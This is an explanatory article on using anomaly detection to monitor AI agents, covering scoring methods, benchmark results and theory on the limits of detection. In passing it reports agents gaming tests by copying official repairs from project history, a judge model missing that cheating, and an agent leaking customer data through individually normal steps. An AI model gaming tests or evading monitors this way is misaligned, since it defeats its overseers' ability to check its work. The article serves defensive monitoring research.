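# Anomaly and novelty detection for catching AI actions that match no known violation

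## What is anomaly detection, and why use it to watch an AI?

Anomaly detection means finding cases that differ from a record of normal ones. Banks use it to flag unusual card payments, and computer-security teams have used it since the 1980s to look for intruders. Researchers now apply it to AI systems, especially agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a file editor, a web browser or a command line.

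The reason to watch an AI agent with anomaly detection is that a list of forbidden acts catches only what its author thought of. Suppose someone has to check what an agent did overnight on a company's servers. They can list forbidden acts, such as deleting backups or mailing out passwords, and search the record for each one. But the search will miss an *unmodelled action*, which here means one that breaks the rules or does harm in a way the monitor's designers never described.

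Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, give an example from SWE-bench, a test in which agents repair known faults in real software. Some agents ran `git log`, a command that lists the recorded changes to a project, and copied the official repair they found there. Programmers look through a project's history all the time, so it would have been odd to ban the command in advance. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, to judge such an action. It rated the action as non-suspicious and called it "a routine investigation step". It recognised the cheating only when they gave it the report of the problem, which in effect told it what to look for. Zhong and colleagues claim that nobody can count on a judge to catch a kind of misbehaviour it hasn't been primed to recognise. They do not claim that judges will keep failing in this way, and this example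 is one case with one judge.

Lists can also miss conduct that their authors foresaw, if it can take many forms. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) describes an investigation of why models had scored unexpectedly low on a hacking exercise. They had scored low partly because they refused to do it. The wording of the refusals varied from one model generation to the next, and some clear refusals contained no obvious keyword to search for.

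### Known patterns and departures from normal

Computer security researchers faced this problem decades ago. In *An Application of Pattern Matching in Intrusion Detection*, Kumar and Spafford (1994) divide intrusion detection into two approaches. In what they call misuse detection (known-pattern detection, in plainer terms), someone writes down the pattern of an attack in advance and a program looks for it. Their example is the pair of software bugs that the Internet Worm exploited in 1988. In anomaly detection, a program builds up a description of acceptable behaviour and flags whatever falls outside it. If a user only works from the office between nine and five, late-night activity on that account is anomalous and might be an intrusion. The same activity would be normal for a colleague who always logs in after hours.

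The classic version of the anomaly approach is a model that Dorothy Denning published in 1987, according to *Intrusion Classification*, a page from COAST, a security research group at Purdue University. The model uses metrics, which are quantities that accumulate over some period, such as the average processor load, the number of network connections per minute, and the number of processes per user. Normal use gives each metric a usual range, and a significant deviation from that range counts as a possible sign of intrusion. Denning explicitly assumed that exploiting a system's weaknesses involves using the system abnormally, so abnormal patterns of use can reveal violations.

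Kumar and Spafford think that assumption is reasonable for an outsider who breaks into an account without knowing how its owner behaves. An AI agent is more like an employee, because it has its own permissions and mostly uses them to do work somebody asked for. This similarity weakens the assumption, since an employee's misdeeds can look a lot like the job, but it also strengthens the case for watching behaviour at all. Kumar and Spafford point out that access controls are no help against insiders, because they control whether a user may open a file but not what the user does with it afterwards.

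When Kumar and Spafford were writing, most systems used both known-pattern detection and statistical anomaly detection. In their judgment, known-pattern detection is of little use against future intrusions of an unknown kind. Statistical anomaly detection, meanwhile, misses intrusions that someone has to watch for specifically.

### The vocabulary, in a small example

Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to handle refund requests. One complete run of the agent on a task, including its messages, tool calls and results, is a *session* (papers often call it a trajectory or trace). Staff have read 1,000 past sessions and found nothing wrong. Those sessions form the *reference set*, the stored examples of conduct that people trust to be normal and that the detector compares with new conduct. In the strict sense, an *anomaly detector* learns only from the reference set, with no examples of violations.

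Suppose this detector simply counts the customer records that the agent opened in a session and subtracts the median count in the reference set. The result is the session's *anomaly score*, and a higher score means a more unusual session. The detector raises an alarm when the score is above a set *threshold*. Real detectors compute scores from many features at once.

A careful investigation of nine new sessions later establishes that five were innocent and four were violations. The innocent sessions scored 1, 2, 4, 5 and 9, and the violations scored 3, 7, 12 and 20. With the threshold at 6, three of the four violations trigger an alarm, so the *detection rate* is 75%. One of the five innocent sessions also triggers an alarm, so the *false-alarm rate* is 20%. Raising the threshold to 10 eliminates the false alarm but misses the violation that scored 7, so the detection rate falls to 50%.

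Young notes in *Foundations of Computer Security* that a detector can easily avoid missing violations by flagging everything, or avoid false alarms by flagging nothing. Keeping both errors low at once is hard, so researchers often report the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, sometimes just AUC), which does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent case. In the example, 4 violations and 5 innocent sessions make 20 pairs. The violation that scored 3 is higher than two innocent sessions, the one that scored 7 is higher than four, and the other two are higher than all five. The violation therefore scores higher in 16 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.8. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

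All of these numbers depend on the reference set, which is harder to choose than the shop example suggests. The cheating that Zhong and colleagues look for stands out against the records of other agents, or of the same agent on other tasks, but it may not stand out against the cheating agent's own record, where it can form a dense, ordinary-looking cluster. Their tool therefore compares groups of sessions and highlights what one group does more than the rest, rather than flagging actions that are rare overall.

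Organisations seem to disagree about whether they can establish what normal behaviour is for their AI agents. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* reports on a survey by Abnormal AI, a security vendor. Nearly half of the respondents said their organisations were not at all effective at establishing and maintaining a baseline for agents, while about two in five said theirs were very or extremely effective. These are self-ratings in a vendor's survey, so the exact shares deserve little weight, but such a wide split suggests that the organisations have either very different agents or very different ideas of what a baseline is.

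### What a monitor can watch

The most obvious data to monitor is the agent's actions: which tools it called, in what order, with what inputs, and what came back. A detector can also monitor the text a model writes, including its answers and any written reasoning. Written reasoning is convenient to read but risky to depend on. Zhong and colleagues cite OpenAI research that found that training a model not to write "bad thoughts" may remove the intent from its text but not from the model.

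A monitor can also look inside the model. A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer to produce an output. These intermediate numbers are called *activations*. A language model computes a new list at every layer for each word or fragment of a word, and a list often has thousands of numbers. A program can compare the lists from different inputs, even though a person can't read them directly.

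Linear probes and anomaly detectors can both use these activations and are easy to confuse, but they work differently. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the sum exceeds a cut-off. Training sets the weights using labelled activations, say from a few hundred honest answers and a few hundred dishonest ones. A probe is therefore a form of known-pattern detection, because somebody had to think of dishonesty and collect examples of it. An anomaly detector gets only the reference set and measures how far new activations lie from the stored ones. It can in principle react to a kind of misconduct that nobody has named, but its alarm carries no label, so a person still has to find out what happened.

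Researchers do not always name their systems according to this distinction. *TrajAD* (2026) presents "trajectory anomaly detection" for agents, but it treats annotated examples of faulty sessions as essential for learning to spot anomalies. A system trained this way learns from examples of the kinds of fault it is meant to detect.

### Asking a language model an open question

A monitor can also be a language model that reads the record of a session and answers a question about it. If the question is "did the agent delete any backups?", the model is doing a more flexible form of known-pattern detection. If the question is "is anything here unexpected?", it is looking for anomalies. It needs neither labelled violations nor a reference set for this, because its standard for what is normal comes from its training. It can also explain its answer in words, whereas a score alone gives no explanation.

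*Seven simple steps* recommends starting with broad requests such as "identify any errors" and narrowing down later. It also suggests that a reviewer which sorts cases into categories should have an "other" category and explain what it puts there, so that new patterns can be noticed. One drawback of language-model judges is their delay, which *Trajectory Guard* (2026) puts at 556 to 734 milliseconds, against 32 for the small detector it presents for sequences of agent actions. A more serious weakness, seen in the `git log` episode, is that a reviewer with a broad idea of normal may judge a violation to be normal.

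Zhong and colleagues found that giving reviewers examples of cheating helped one model but hurt a stronger one. They tested this on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that are impossible to pass without cheating. The reviewers already had instructions to look for cheating and a scoring rubric, to which the researchers added six hand-picked examples of actual cheating. For GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, the AUROC rose from 0.679 to 0.712, and the detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate rose from 36.3% to 43.7%. For the stronger GPT-5.4-mini, the AUROC fell from 0.967 to 0.926, and the detection rate at the same false-alarm rate fell from 86% to 58%.

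Zhong and colleagues suggest that the examples may have anchored the stronger model on those tricks at the expense of its broader reasoning. This is a guess based on one benchmark, but if it is right, a list of examples can narrow what a reviewer looks for and make it perform worse. The results also show that a small drop in AUROC can accompany a large loss of detections. AUROC fell by only 0.041, but detections fell by nearly a third at a false-alarm rate someone might actually choose.

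### Unusual conduct and harmful conduct

An action can be a violation, an anomaly, both or neither. Kumar and Spafford hold that each of these four combinations has a probability above zero, which means Denning's assumption has exceptions and some violations are not anomalies. The table gives an example of each combination for an AI agent.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual** | The agent reads a source file and runs the tests. No alarm, correctly. | The agent saves customer data to a working file, as it often does, and shares it too widely. No alarm: a missed violation. |
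| **Unusual** | The agent gets stuck and repeats the same search forty times. A false alarm. | The agent copies the official repair out of a project's history. A correct alarm. |

Harmful conduct that is also usual is the worst case for an anomaly detector. *SafetyDrift* (2026) describes an agent whose task is to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches the customer database, reads emails containing personal details, as it arguably must, and saves the data to a working file. If it then sends the team that file with the personal details still in it, it has leaked them, though no single step looked odd. Kumar and Spafford had already noticed that an intrusion by a human can consist of activities that are not anomalous individually. A detector that scores whole sessions has a better chance of catching such cases than one that scores single steps, but only if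 the combination of steps is itself unusual. Zhong and colleagues concede that their own tool's signal weakens when every agent in the comparison misbehaves equally often.

Agents also do many unusual but harmless things, which are a different kind of nuisance. Infinite loops and redundant actions, which *TrajAD* lists among agents' common faults, waste time and money but break no rule. Some unusual actions are not faults at all. Help Net Security notes that an agent may open a system that the person who gave it the task never uses directly. The record of that action is not enough to judge whether it was proper, so a security team may also need to know what the task was and whose permissions the agent used.

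An alarm means that behaviour departs from the reference set, and someone still has to judge whether the behaviour was wrong. Zhong and colleagues deliberately designed their tool to show distinctive behaviour to a human reviewer without trying to classify it as good or bad.

An operator's agents might complete one million sessions a month, ten of which contain a violation that nobody listed. The operator does not know how many such sessions there are or which ones they are, and it has no earlier example of the violation to train a probe on or describe to a reviewer. It does have a very large record of sessions that went fine as far as anyone can tell, and a limited number of people to read whatever a detector flags.

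## How does a detector measure how unusual something is?

The refund shop's detector counted only customer records, so it would miss a session that was unusual in any other way. A handful of standard methods combine several measurements, or features, into one anomaly score. Most come from research on *out-of-distribution* detection, which means spotting inputs drawn from a different probability distribution than the reference set. Most of that research used images. In the formulas below, a high score means "unusual", though papers often flip the sign so that it means "normal".

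### Distance from the reference set

Suppose the shop tracks two features per session: how many customer records the agent opened and how many refund requests it handled. Staff rescale each feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 across the reference set. Their correlation is 0.9, since an agent with more requests needs to open more records.

In one new session, at (1.5, 1.5), the agent opened many records and handled many requests. In another, at (1.5, −1.5), it opened just as many records but handled few requests. Both points are a straight-line distance of 2.12 from the centre, and neither session is extreme on any single feature. But the reference set contains hardly any sessions in which an agent opened many customer records to handle few requests.

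*Mahalanobis distance* picks this up, because it measures distance relative to how much the reference set varies in each direction. The squared distance is

$$d^2(x) = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the reference set and $\Sigma$ is its covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. For the shop's two features this works out as $(x_1^2 - 1.8\,x_1x_2 + x_2^2)/0.19$. The busy session at (1.5, 1.5) gets 0.45/0.19, or about 2.4, and the session at (1.5, −1.5) gets 8.55/0.19, which is 45. Along the diagonal where both features rise together the variance is 1.9, while across that diagonal it is only 0.1, so a step across it counts 19 times as much.

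The formula assumes that normal sessions form one elliptical cloud. If the shop has quick sessions and long sessions with nothing in between, the average may fall in the gap, and a session at that average would score 0 even though nobody has ever seen one like it. *SABRE* (2026) describes the usual version for neural networks, which gives each known class its own average and measures the distance to the nearest one.

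*Nearest-neighbour distance* doesn't assume a shape. It is the average distance from a new case $z$ to the $k$ closest cases in the reference set:

$$A(z) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert z - z_{(i)} \rVert$$

*Model-free Test Time Adaptation for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) builds on this score and sets the threshold so that 95% of held-back normal cases pass. Nearest-neighbour methods work well when the reference cases form separate clusters, but individual reference cases can strongly affect the score. With $k = 1$, a single unnoticed violation in the reference set makes every repeat of it look normal.

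Irrelevant features also make both distances less reliable. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, took the features that image classifiers compute and kept only the directions that best separated a given set of outliers from normal images. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with one set of outliers made detection of other sets worse. Someone who doesn't know what the violation looks like can't choose the right directions in advance.

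Sometimes the features lack the information needed to detect an anomaly. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and checked whether Mahalanobis distance could pick out dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the network had never needed to learn how a dog differs from a cat.

### Likelihood and surprisal

A detector can estimate how probable each case is instead of measuring a distance. The designer fits a probability model $p$ to the reference set and uses the negative log-likelihood, $A(x) = -\log p(x)$, as the score. The survey *Anomaly Detection and Generation with Diffusion Models* (2025) states the underlying premise that anomalies lie in regions of low density. If $p$ is a single Gaussian (the multi-dimensional bell curve), the negative log-likelihood is half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant, so the two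 scores rank all cases the same way. The rankings differ when $p$ is a more flexible model, such as a neural network.

Language models make this score easy to compute for text, including the record of an agent's session. A language model gives a probability for each token (a word or fragment of a word) given the tokens before it, and the negative logarithm of that probability is the token's *surprisal*. Since the probability of a sequence is the product of these probabilities, its negative log-likelihood is the sum of the surprisals. Long sequences would always get high sums, so it is common to divide by the length $T$:

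$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

With base-2 logarithms, three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 have surprisals of 1, 2 and 3 bits, which average 2 bits.

Mean surprisal has problems as a detector of misconduct. It measures how far a session departs from the language model's training data, so with a general-purpose model, an ordinary session full of the shop's product codes could get a high score unless someone first trains the model on the reference set. Averaging also hides short events. If ten tokens in a 1,000-token session form a harmful command at 12 bits each and the rest average 2 bits, the mean rises only to 2.1 bits. An agent stuck in a loop may even get a very low score, because repeated text is easy to predict.

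Likelihood scores have even made unfamiliar images look less unusual than familiar ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow, a neural network that computes exact likelihoods, on small photos of animals and vehicles. They then measured negative log-likelihood per number in the image, which is lower for images the network rates as more likely. Held-back photos of the same kind averaged 3.464 bits, while pictures of house numbers, which were not in the training data, averaged 2.389 bits. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image. A network trained on house numbers did not rate animals and vehicles as more likely.

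In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) quote an AUROC of 0.064 for a likelihood test with Glow on this pair of datasets. Chance would give 0.5, so reversing the test's ranking would work much better.

### Why the most likely case can be abnormal

Part of the problem may be that "low likelihood" and "atypical" are different things. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps in a session, and each step independently has a 10% chance of failing, say because a website times out. The single most likely sequence has no failures, since success is likelier at every step. But a session with no failures happens only about once in 38,000 runs. Most sessions have around ten failures, because about 17 trillion different sequences have exactly ten and only one has none.

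A likelihood score therefore ranks the flawless session as the most normal one possible. A *typicality* score compares the surprisal with its expected value, which is the *entropy* of the distribution. The flawless session has 0.15 bits of surprisal per step where 0.47 would be normal, so it is suspiciously unsurprising. (It might mean that the agent has stopped visiting the websites and is making up the results.)

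The same thing happens with continuous features. In a Gaussian with $d$ independent features of variance 1, the density is highest at the centre. But the squared distance of a sample from the centre is a sum of $d$ terms that average 1 each, so the distance is close to $\sqrt{d}$. With 1,000 features, this is about 31.6, and practically every sample lies between 29 and 34 from the centre. Samples therefore lie near a thin shell, and almost none lie near the point of highest density, because the region around it has so little volume.

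Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed this as the explanation for the house numbers. Their test takes a batch of $M$ cases and computes

$$\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - H\right|$$

where $H$ is the entropy, which they estimate from the training data. Because of the absolute value, the test raises an alarm when a batch is too unlikely or too likely. It caught several of the cases where plain likelihood fails, though results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between types of generative model.

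A typicality test can also miss unusual cases, because an unusual combination of features can still produce a typical score. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty* (Osada, Takahashi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the point (√5, 0, 0, 0, 0) in five dimensions. The point lies exactly on the shell, so a test that checks only distance from the centre passes it, even though one feature accounts for the whole distance.

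Typicality is also not a settled explanation for the house numbers. According to *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), other researchers blame errors in the fitted model or argue that low-level details common to many image collections dominate the likelihood.

The failure seems to be much rarer outside images. Kim and colleagues compared 14 detectors on 47 tabular datasets, most with fewer than 100 features. A plain likelihood score from a normalizing flow (the family of networks that Glow belongs to) had the best average AUROC, 0.858, and the best average rank. They attribute this to tables having fewer features and weaker correlations than images. All 14 detectors' scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose each detector's settings to maximise its average AUROC on these same datasets, which requires labelled anomalies.

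The likelihood score performed worse when the features were numerical summaries of text. Its AUROC was 0.759 on a news dataset, 0.655 on newsgroup posts and 0.501 on film reviews, which is chance. This suggests that likelihood would probably work better on a modest table of counts per session than on a numerical summary of the session's text, though none of these datasets contained data from agents.

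Likelihood also depends on how the designer writes the features down. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review for physicists, notes that even a perfect estimate of the density doesn't guarantee good anomaly detection. Suppose the logarithm of a session's length in minutes follows a standard bell curve. The density is then highest at one minute if the designer records the logarithm, but at about 22 seconds if the designer records plain minutes. Both densities are exactly right for the same sessions, but the session that counts as most normal is different in each.

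### Classifier confidence and energy

Someone who already has a classifier can use its uncertainty as an anomaly score. The shop might have one that sorts sessions into refunds, exchanges and complaints. For each class $k$, the classifier computes a raw number $f_k(x)$, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The score is one minus the highest probability, $1 - \max_k p(k \mid x)$.

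Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, introduced this as a simple baseline. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". With a classifier for small photos of animals and vehicles, the score separated normal images from pictures of scenes with an AUROC of 0.95. It did worse on text, with an AUROC of 0.75 for newsgroup topics that the classifier had not been trained on and 0.61 for telling words in blog posts from words in newspaper articles.

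A classifier's confidence can be a useful anomaly score even when it is misleading, because only the ranking of inputs matters. One handwritten-digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, but the AUROC for detecting noise was still 0.90 because the classifier was usually even more confident about real digits.

The *energy score*, $-\log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$, reflects the overall size of the logits $f_k(x)$, which softmax discards. Suppose a two-class model gives one input logits of 2 and 0 and another input logits of 12 and 10. Softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, so both inputs get a top probability of 88%. Their energy scores are about −2.1 and −12.1. A higher score means a more unusual input, so the first input, which matched neither class well, is rated more unusual.

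Classifier-based anomaly scores rely on the classifier being unsure about unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues object that being unsure which class an input belongs to is different from the input belonging to none of them. A classifier of cats and dogs may be confident about an aeroplane, and a normal session that is half refund and half complaint would get a high anomaly score.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) provides good evidence for this objection. The 2016 score separated normal images from outliers with an average AUROC of 0.907 when the classifier had labelled the normal images correctly, but only 0.677 when it had mislabelled them. The AUROC for nearest-neighbour distance fell much less, from 0.891 to 0.840. To a large extent, then, the 2016 score detects the classifier's mistakes.

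### Reconstruction error and one-class boundaries

An *autoencoder* is a neural network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. If the network was trained only on the reference set, it should rebuild normal cases well and strange ones badly. The score is the size of the difference between the input and the rebuilt version, $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert$. This assumes that normal cases lie on or near a lower-dimensional surface and anomalies lie off it.

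With the shop's two features, the simplest version describes each session by its position along the diagonal and rebuilds it as a point on that line. The busy session at (1.5, 1.5) is already on the line, so its error is 0. The session at (1.5, −1.5) is rebuilt as (0, 0), which gives an error of 2.12. But this version misses a session at (6, 6), where both counts are six standard deviations above average. Its error is also 0, even though its squared Mahalanobis distance is 38. More flexible autoencoders can have the same weakness, because one that rebuilds things well in general will also rebuild some anomalies well.

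*One-class* methods draw a boundary around the reference set. A typical version transforms the features with a function $\phi$ and looks for a small sphere, with centre $c$ and radius $R$, that contains most of the transformed reference cases. The score for a case with features $x$ is $\lVert \phi(x) - c \rVert^2 - R^2$, which is positive outside the sphere. In Deep SVDD, a neural network learns $\phi$. Designers have to prevent the network from sending every input to $c$, which would make the sphere as small as possible but give all cases the same score. The one-class support vector machine, an older, related method, separates the transformed data from the origin instead.

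On the tabular datasets that Kim and colleagues tested, Deep SVDD had an average AUROC of 0.769 and the one-class support vector machine 0.656. Much simpler methods did better, including one that compares how densely cases are packed around a given case with how densely they are packed around its neighbours (0.817).

### Does any score win everywhere?

No detector has consistently beaten the others in any broad comparison so far. Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one image classifier, which had the same architecture and training data but were trained with different methods. SCALE, which adjusts the network's activations and is usually paired with an energy score, had the best average rank, 5.15. GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers, had an average rank of 6.54 and more consistent results. The 2016 baseline was among the lower-ranked detectors.

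The pairing of detector and classifier explained 21% of the variance in AUROC, far more than either one alone. SCALE did very well with standard training but sometimes poorly with newer training recipes, while scores that use distances or feature statistics were generally steadier. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) cites medical and industrial benchmarks in which many detectors' results also varied substantially outside the setting they were developed in.

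The results change again with harder outliers. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 images that were mislabelled in a standard test set and belonged to none of its 1,000 classes. A variant of Mahalanobis distance was the best score for six of the eight classifiers they trained or adapted to that set. But at a 5% false-alarm rate, the best combination of classifier and score detected only 35.6% of the outliers.

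Sometimes no detector works well. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors in 264 settings on networks that predict the properties of materials. Every detector that learned without labelled outliers had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance. Even probes trained with labels averaged only about 0.54, so the features probably contained little information that any score could have used.

Published results may also overstate how well detectors catch unmodelled actions. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) points out that researchers often fit or tune a detector on some outliers from a dataset, then test it on others from the same dataset. The detector can score well by recognising the dataset, even if it is bad at detecting novelty. The operator with a million sessions a month can't tune a detector this way, because it has no sample of the unmodelled actions it wants to catch.

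It makes sense to combine several scores, since they miss different things. *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that its combination beats existing detectors on standard image benchmarks. This result is self-reported and limited to image classifiers, and it doesn't show which scores to combine for an agent.

### What the designer has to choose

The choice of features probably matters most. If the shop doesn't record where the agent sent its emails, no formula can detect that it sent them to the wrong place. Adding every available feature isn't a solution either, because irrelevant features make Mahalanobis distance much worse at detecting anomalies.

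The score also depends on the reference set. If the set mixes refund sessions with overnight stock-taking, opening 500 records may look normal for both. If it covers only last month's refunds, a new returns policy could set off repeated alarms. The scoring method should suit the shape of the data. For instance, Mahalanobis distance suits one compact cloud, while nearest neighbours suits several clusters. Any such choice relies partly on a guess about what violations will look like. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, citing a proof that reliable detection from normal data alone requires strong assumptions.

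For agents, the designer also has to decide how to combine step scores into a session score. The mean hides a short event in a long session, as with the ten-token command. Taking the highest step score avoids this, but longer sessions then tend to score higher. If each harmless step has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless session of 10 steps raises a false alarm 1% of the time and one of 1,000 steps 63% of the time. Comparing each session with reference sessions of similar length would help.

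The mean and the maximum don't depend on the order of the steps. Baumgartner, de Souza da Silva and Urteaga (2026) test a whole window of measurements together in *Anomaly detection in time-series via inductive biases in the latent space*. Their network uses the measurements just before each one to convert it into values that should follow a standard bell curve if the process is behaving as expected. A statistical test checks whether the values in the window look like a sample from that curve. This can flag a run of values that are each unremarkable but too similar to one another, or all slightly too high. They tried the method on synthetic and real time series, not on agents' sessions, where the steps are much less uniform.

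A designer who mainly fears one disastrous command would probably choose the maximum, and one who fears slow drift would choose something like the window test. A designer can run both, but innocent sessions then have two chances to set off an alarm.

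## Can a detector cover violations that nobody has described?

An anomaly detector learns without examples of violations, but it still needs assumptions about them. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved that no method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which kinds of abnormal data matter. Any useful detector lets some cases pass, and without such assumptions, violations could look exactly like those cases. Whether a detector can cover violations that nobody has described therefore depends on which assumptions are enough and whether they are plausible for an AI agent.

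### What it means to learn a detector

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, set the problem up with two probability distributions, one for normal cases and one for abnormal ones. A learning algorithm gets $n$ reference cases from the normal distribution and nothing from the abnormal one. It outputs a detector $h$, which then has to sort a mixture in which an unknown share $\alpha$ of the cases is abnormal. In the simplest version the detector's error rate is

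$$R_\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\,F(h) + \alpha\,M(h)$$

where $F$ is the false-alarm rate and $M$ is the share of violations that the detector misses.

If the designer knew both distributions and $\alpha$, there would be nothing to learn. The theory therefore asks for one algorithm that works for a whole collection of pairs of distributions. The collection represents what the designer is willing to assume, and a larger collection means weaker assumptions. Detection is *learnable* for a collection if, for every pair in it and every $\alpha$,

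$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_\alpha(h_n)\right] - \inf_h R_\alpha(h) \le \varepsilon(n)$$

where $h_n$ is the detector learned from $n$ reference cases and $\varepsilon(n)$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. In words, with enough reference cases the learned detector gets as close as anyone likes to the best one available.

### Why overlap rules out learning

Suppose the refund shop records only whether the agent exported the customer list, and that this happens in 20% of normal sessions and in every violation. The distributions for normal sessions and violations overlap, because a session with an export could be either.

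If half of all sessions are violations ($\alpha$ = 50%), the best policy is to flag every export, which gives an error rate of 10%, against 50% for flagging nothing. If only 1% are violations, flagging every export gives an error rate of 19.8%, against 1% for flagging nothing. The better policy changes when one session in six is a violation. But the reference set has 20 exports per 100 sessions whatever the value of $\alpha$. Collecting more of it gives a more precise estimate of the 20% but no information about $\alpha$, so no algorithm can approach the best detector for every $\alpha$.

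Fang and colleagues express this as a condition that any learnable collection must satisfy:

$$\inf_h R_\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_h F(h) + \alpha \inf_h M(h)$$

Detection is learnable only if a single detector can achieve both the lowest possible false-alarm rate and the lowest possible miss rate. Both minimums are zero, since flagging nothing avoids every false alarm and flagging everything avoids every miss. But when the distributions of normal and anomalous actions overlap, every detector makes some mistakes on the shared cases, so none can bring both rates to zero. Detection is therefore not learnable over all pairs of distributions, for any family of detectors in which at least two disagree about what to flag.

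AUROC doesn't depend on $\alpha$ or on a threshold, but it has a similar problem. Suppose the shop doesn't know whether violations always involve an export or never do. With ties counted as half, ranking exports as more unusual gives an AUROC of 0.9 if violations always involve an export and 0.4 if they never do. The opposite ranking gives 0.1 and 0.6, respectively. The shop can't tell from the reference set which case it is in.

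An agent's harmful and harmless actions seem likely to overlap, because much of agents' misconduct consists of ordinary steps. But the overlap depends on which features the detector uses. If the shop also recorded where each export went, harmful exports might no longer overlap with harmless ones.

### Why separation is not enough

Even if violations and normal sessions never overlap, any finite reference set has gaps between its cases. A gap could contain violations, or normal sessions that haven't come up yet. To be sure of catching any violations there, a detector has to flag everything in the gaps, which may include most new normal sessions.

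Fang and colleagues proved that separation is not enough for detectors of limited complexity, a class that includes ordinary neural networks of a fixed size, when the features can take infinitely many values. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) removed the limit on complexity and replaced the usual goal, *uniform* learning, with an easier one, *non-uniform* learning. Uniform learning requires one number of reference cases, fixed in advance, to be enough for every pair in the collection. In non-uniform learning, the number can depend on the pair, and the algorithm may keep drawing reference cases until it has enough. Garov and Chaudhuri showed that separation alone is not enough even for non-uniform learning, which disproved a conjecture from an earlier version of Fang and colleagues' work.

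They also showed that no algorithm can guarantee an expected error rate below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ for all separated pairs. If 1% of sessions are violations ($\alpha = 0.01$), this bound is 0.99%, barely below the 1% error rate of a detector that never raises an alarm. Separation by itself therefore guarantees almost nothing when violations are rare. The bound is a worst case over all separated pairs, so it doesn't predict how a particular detector will do.

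### Assumptions that make learning possible

One assumption that does work is that every violation lies more than a known distance $\tau$ from every possible normal case. The detector can then accept anything within $\tau$ of a reference case and flag the rest. It never misses a violation, and its false-alarm rate falls towards zero as the reference set grows. Garov and Chaudhuri show that this works non-uniformly, and uniformly if the designer also knows a bound on the size of the normal region.

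The number of reference cases can still be very large. Suppose normal sessions fill the whole range from 0 to 1 on each feature and $\tau$ is 0.1. Covering the normal region then takes at least 32 discs of radius $\tau$ with two features, and nearly four billion balls of the same radius with ten. Real sessions probably fill much less of the space because their features are correlated, but a designer who adds features to avoid overlap may need many more reference cases.

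Learning is also possible without a gap if one of the two densities can't change abruptly. Garov and Chaudhuri require the densities at two points a distance $d$ apart to differ by at most $C d^\gamma$, for known $C$ and $\gamma$. If the density of violations meets this condition, violations must be rare near normal cases, so a detector that accepts only small balls around the reference cases will accept few violations. If the density of normal cases meets it, an algorithm can estimate that density and accept only the regions where it is clearly above zero.

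Another option is to assume that the normal region is convex, meaning that everything on a straight line between two normal cases is also normal. The detector can then accept whatever lies between its reference cases. With two or more features, this works only if the normal distribution also has a density. Otherwise, almost all normal cases could lie on the rim of a disc, and a new one would nearly always fall just outside the shape the reference cases span. Convexity would be a poor assumption for a shop that has quick sessions and long sessions but nothing in between.

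Fang and colleagues found that for neural-network detectors, separation is enough if and only if the features can take only finitely many values. In that case, a large enough reference set includes all but the rarest normal inputs, so the detector can flag anything outside the set. The text of a session meets this condition because its length is limited. But a 1,000-token session with 50,000 possible tokens at each position could be any of about $10^{4699}$ texts, so no reference set could come close to covering them.

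Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data and the usual benchmarks happen to have properties that help them. That seems plausible, and it would explain why success on benchmarks doesn't always carry over to other data. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) reported that the accuracy of detectors at the time quickly fell toward chance on realistic high-dimensional images.

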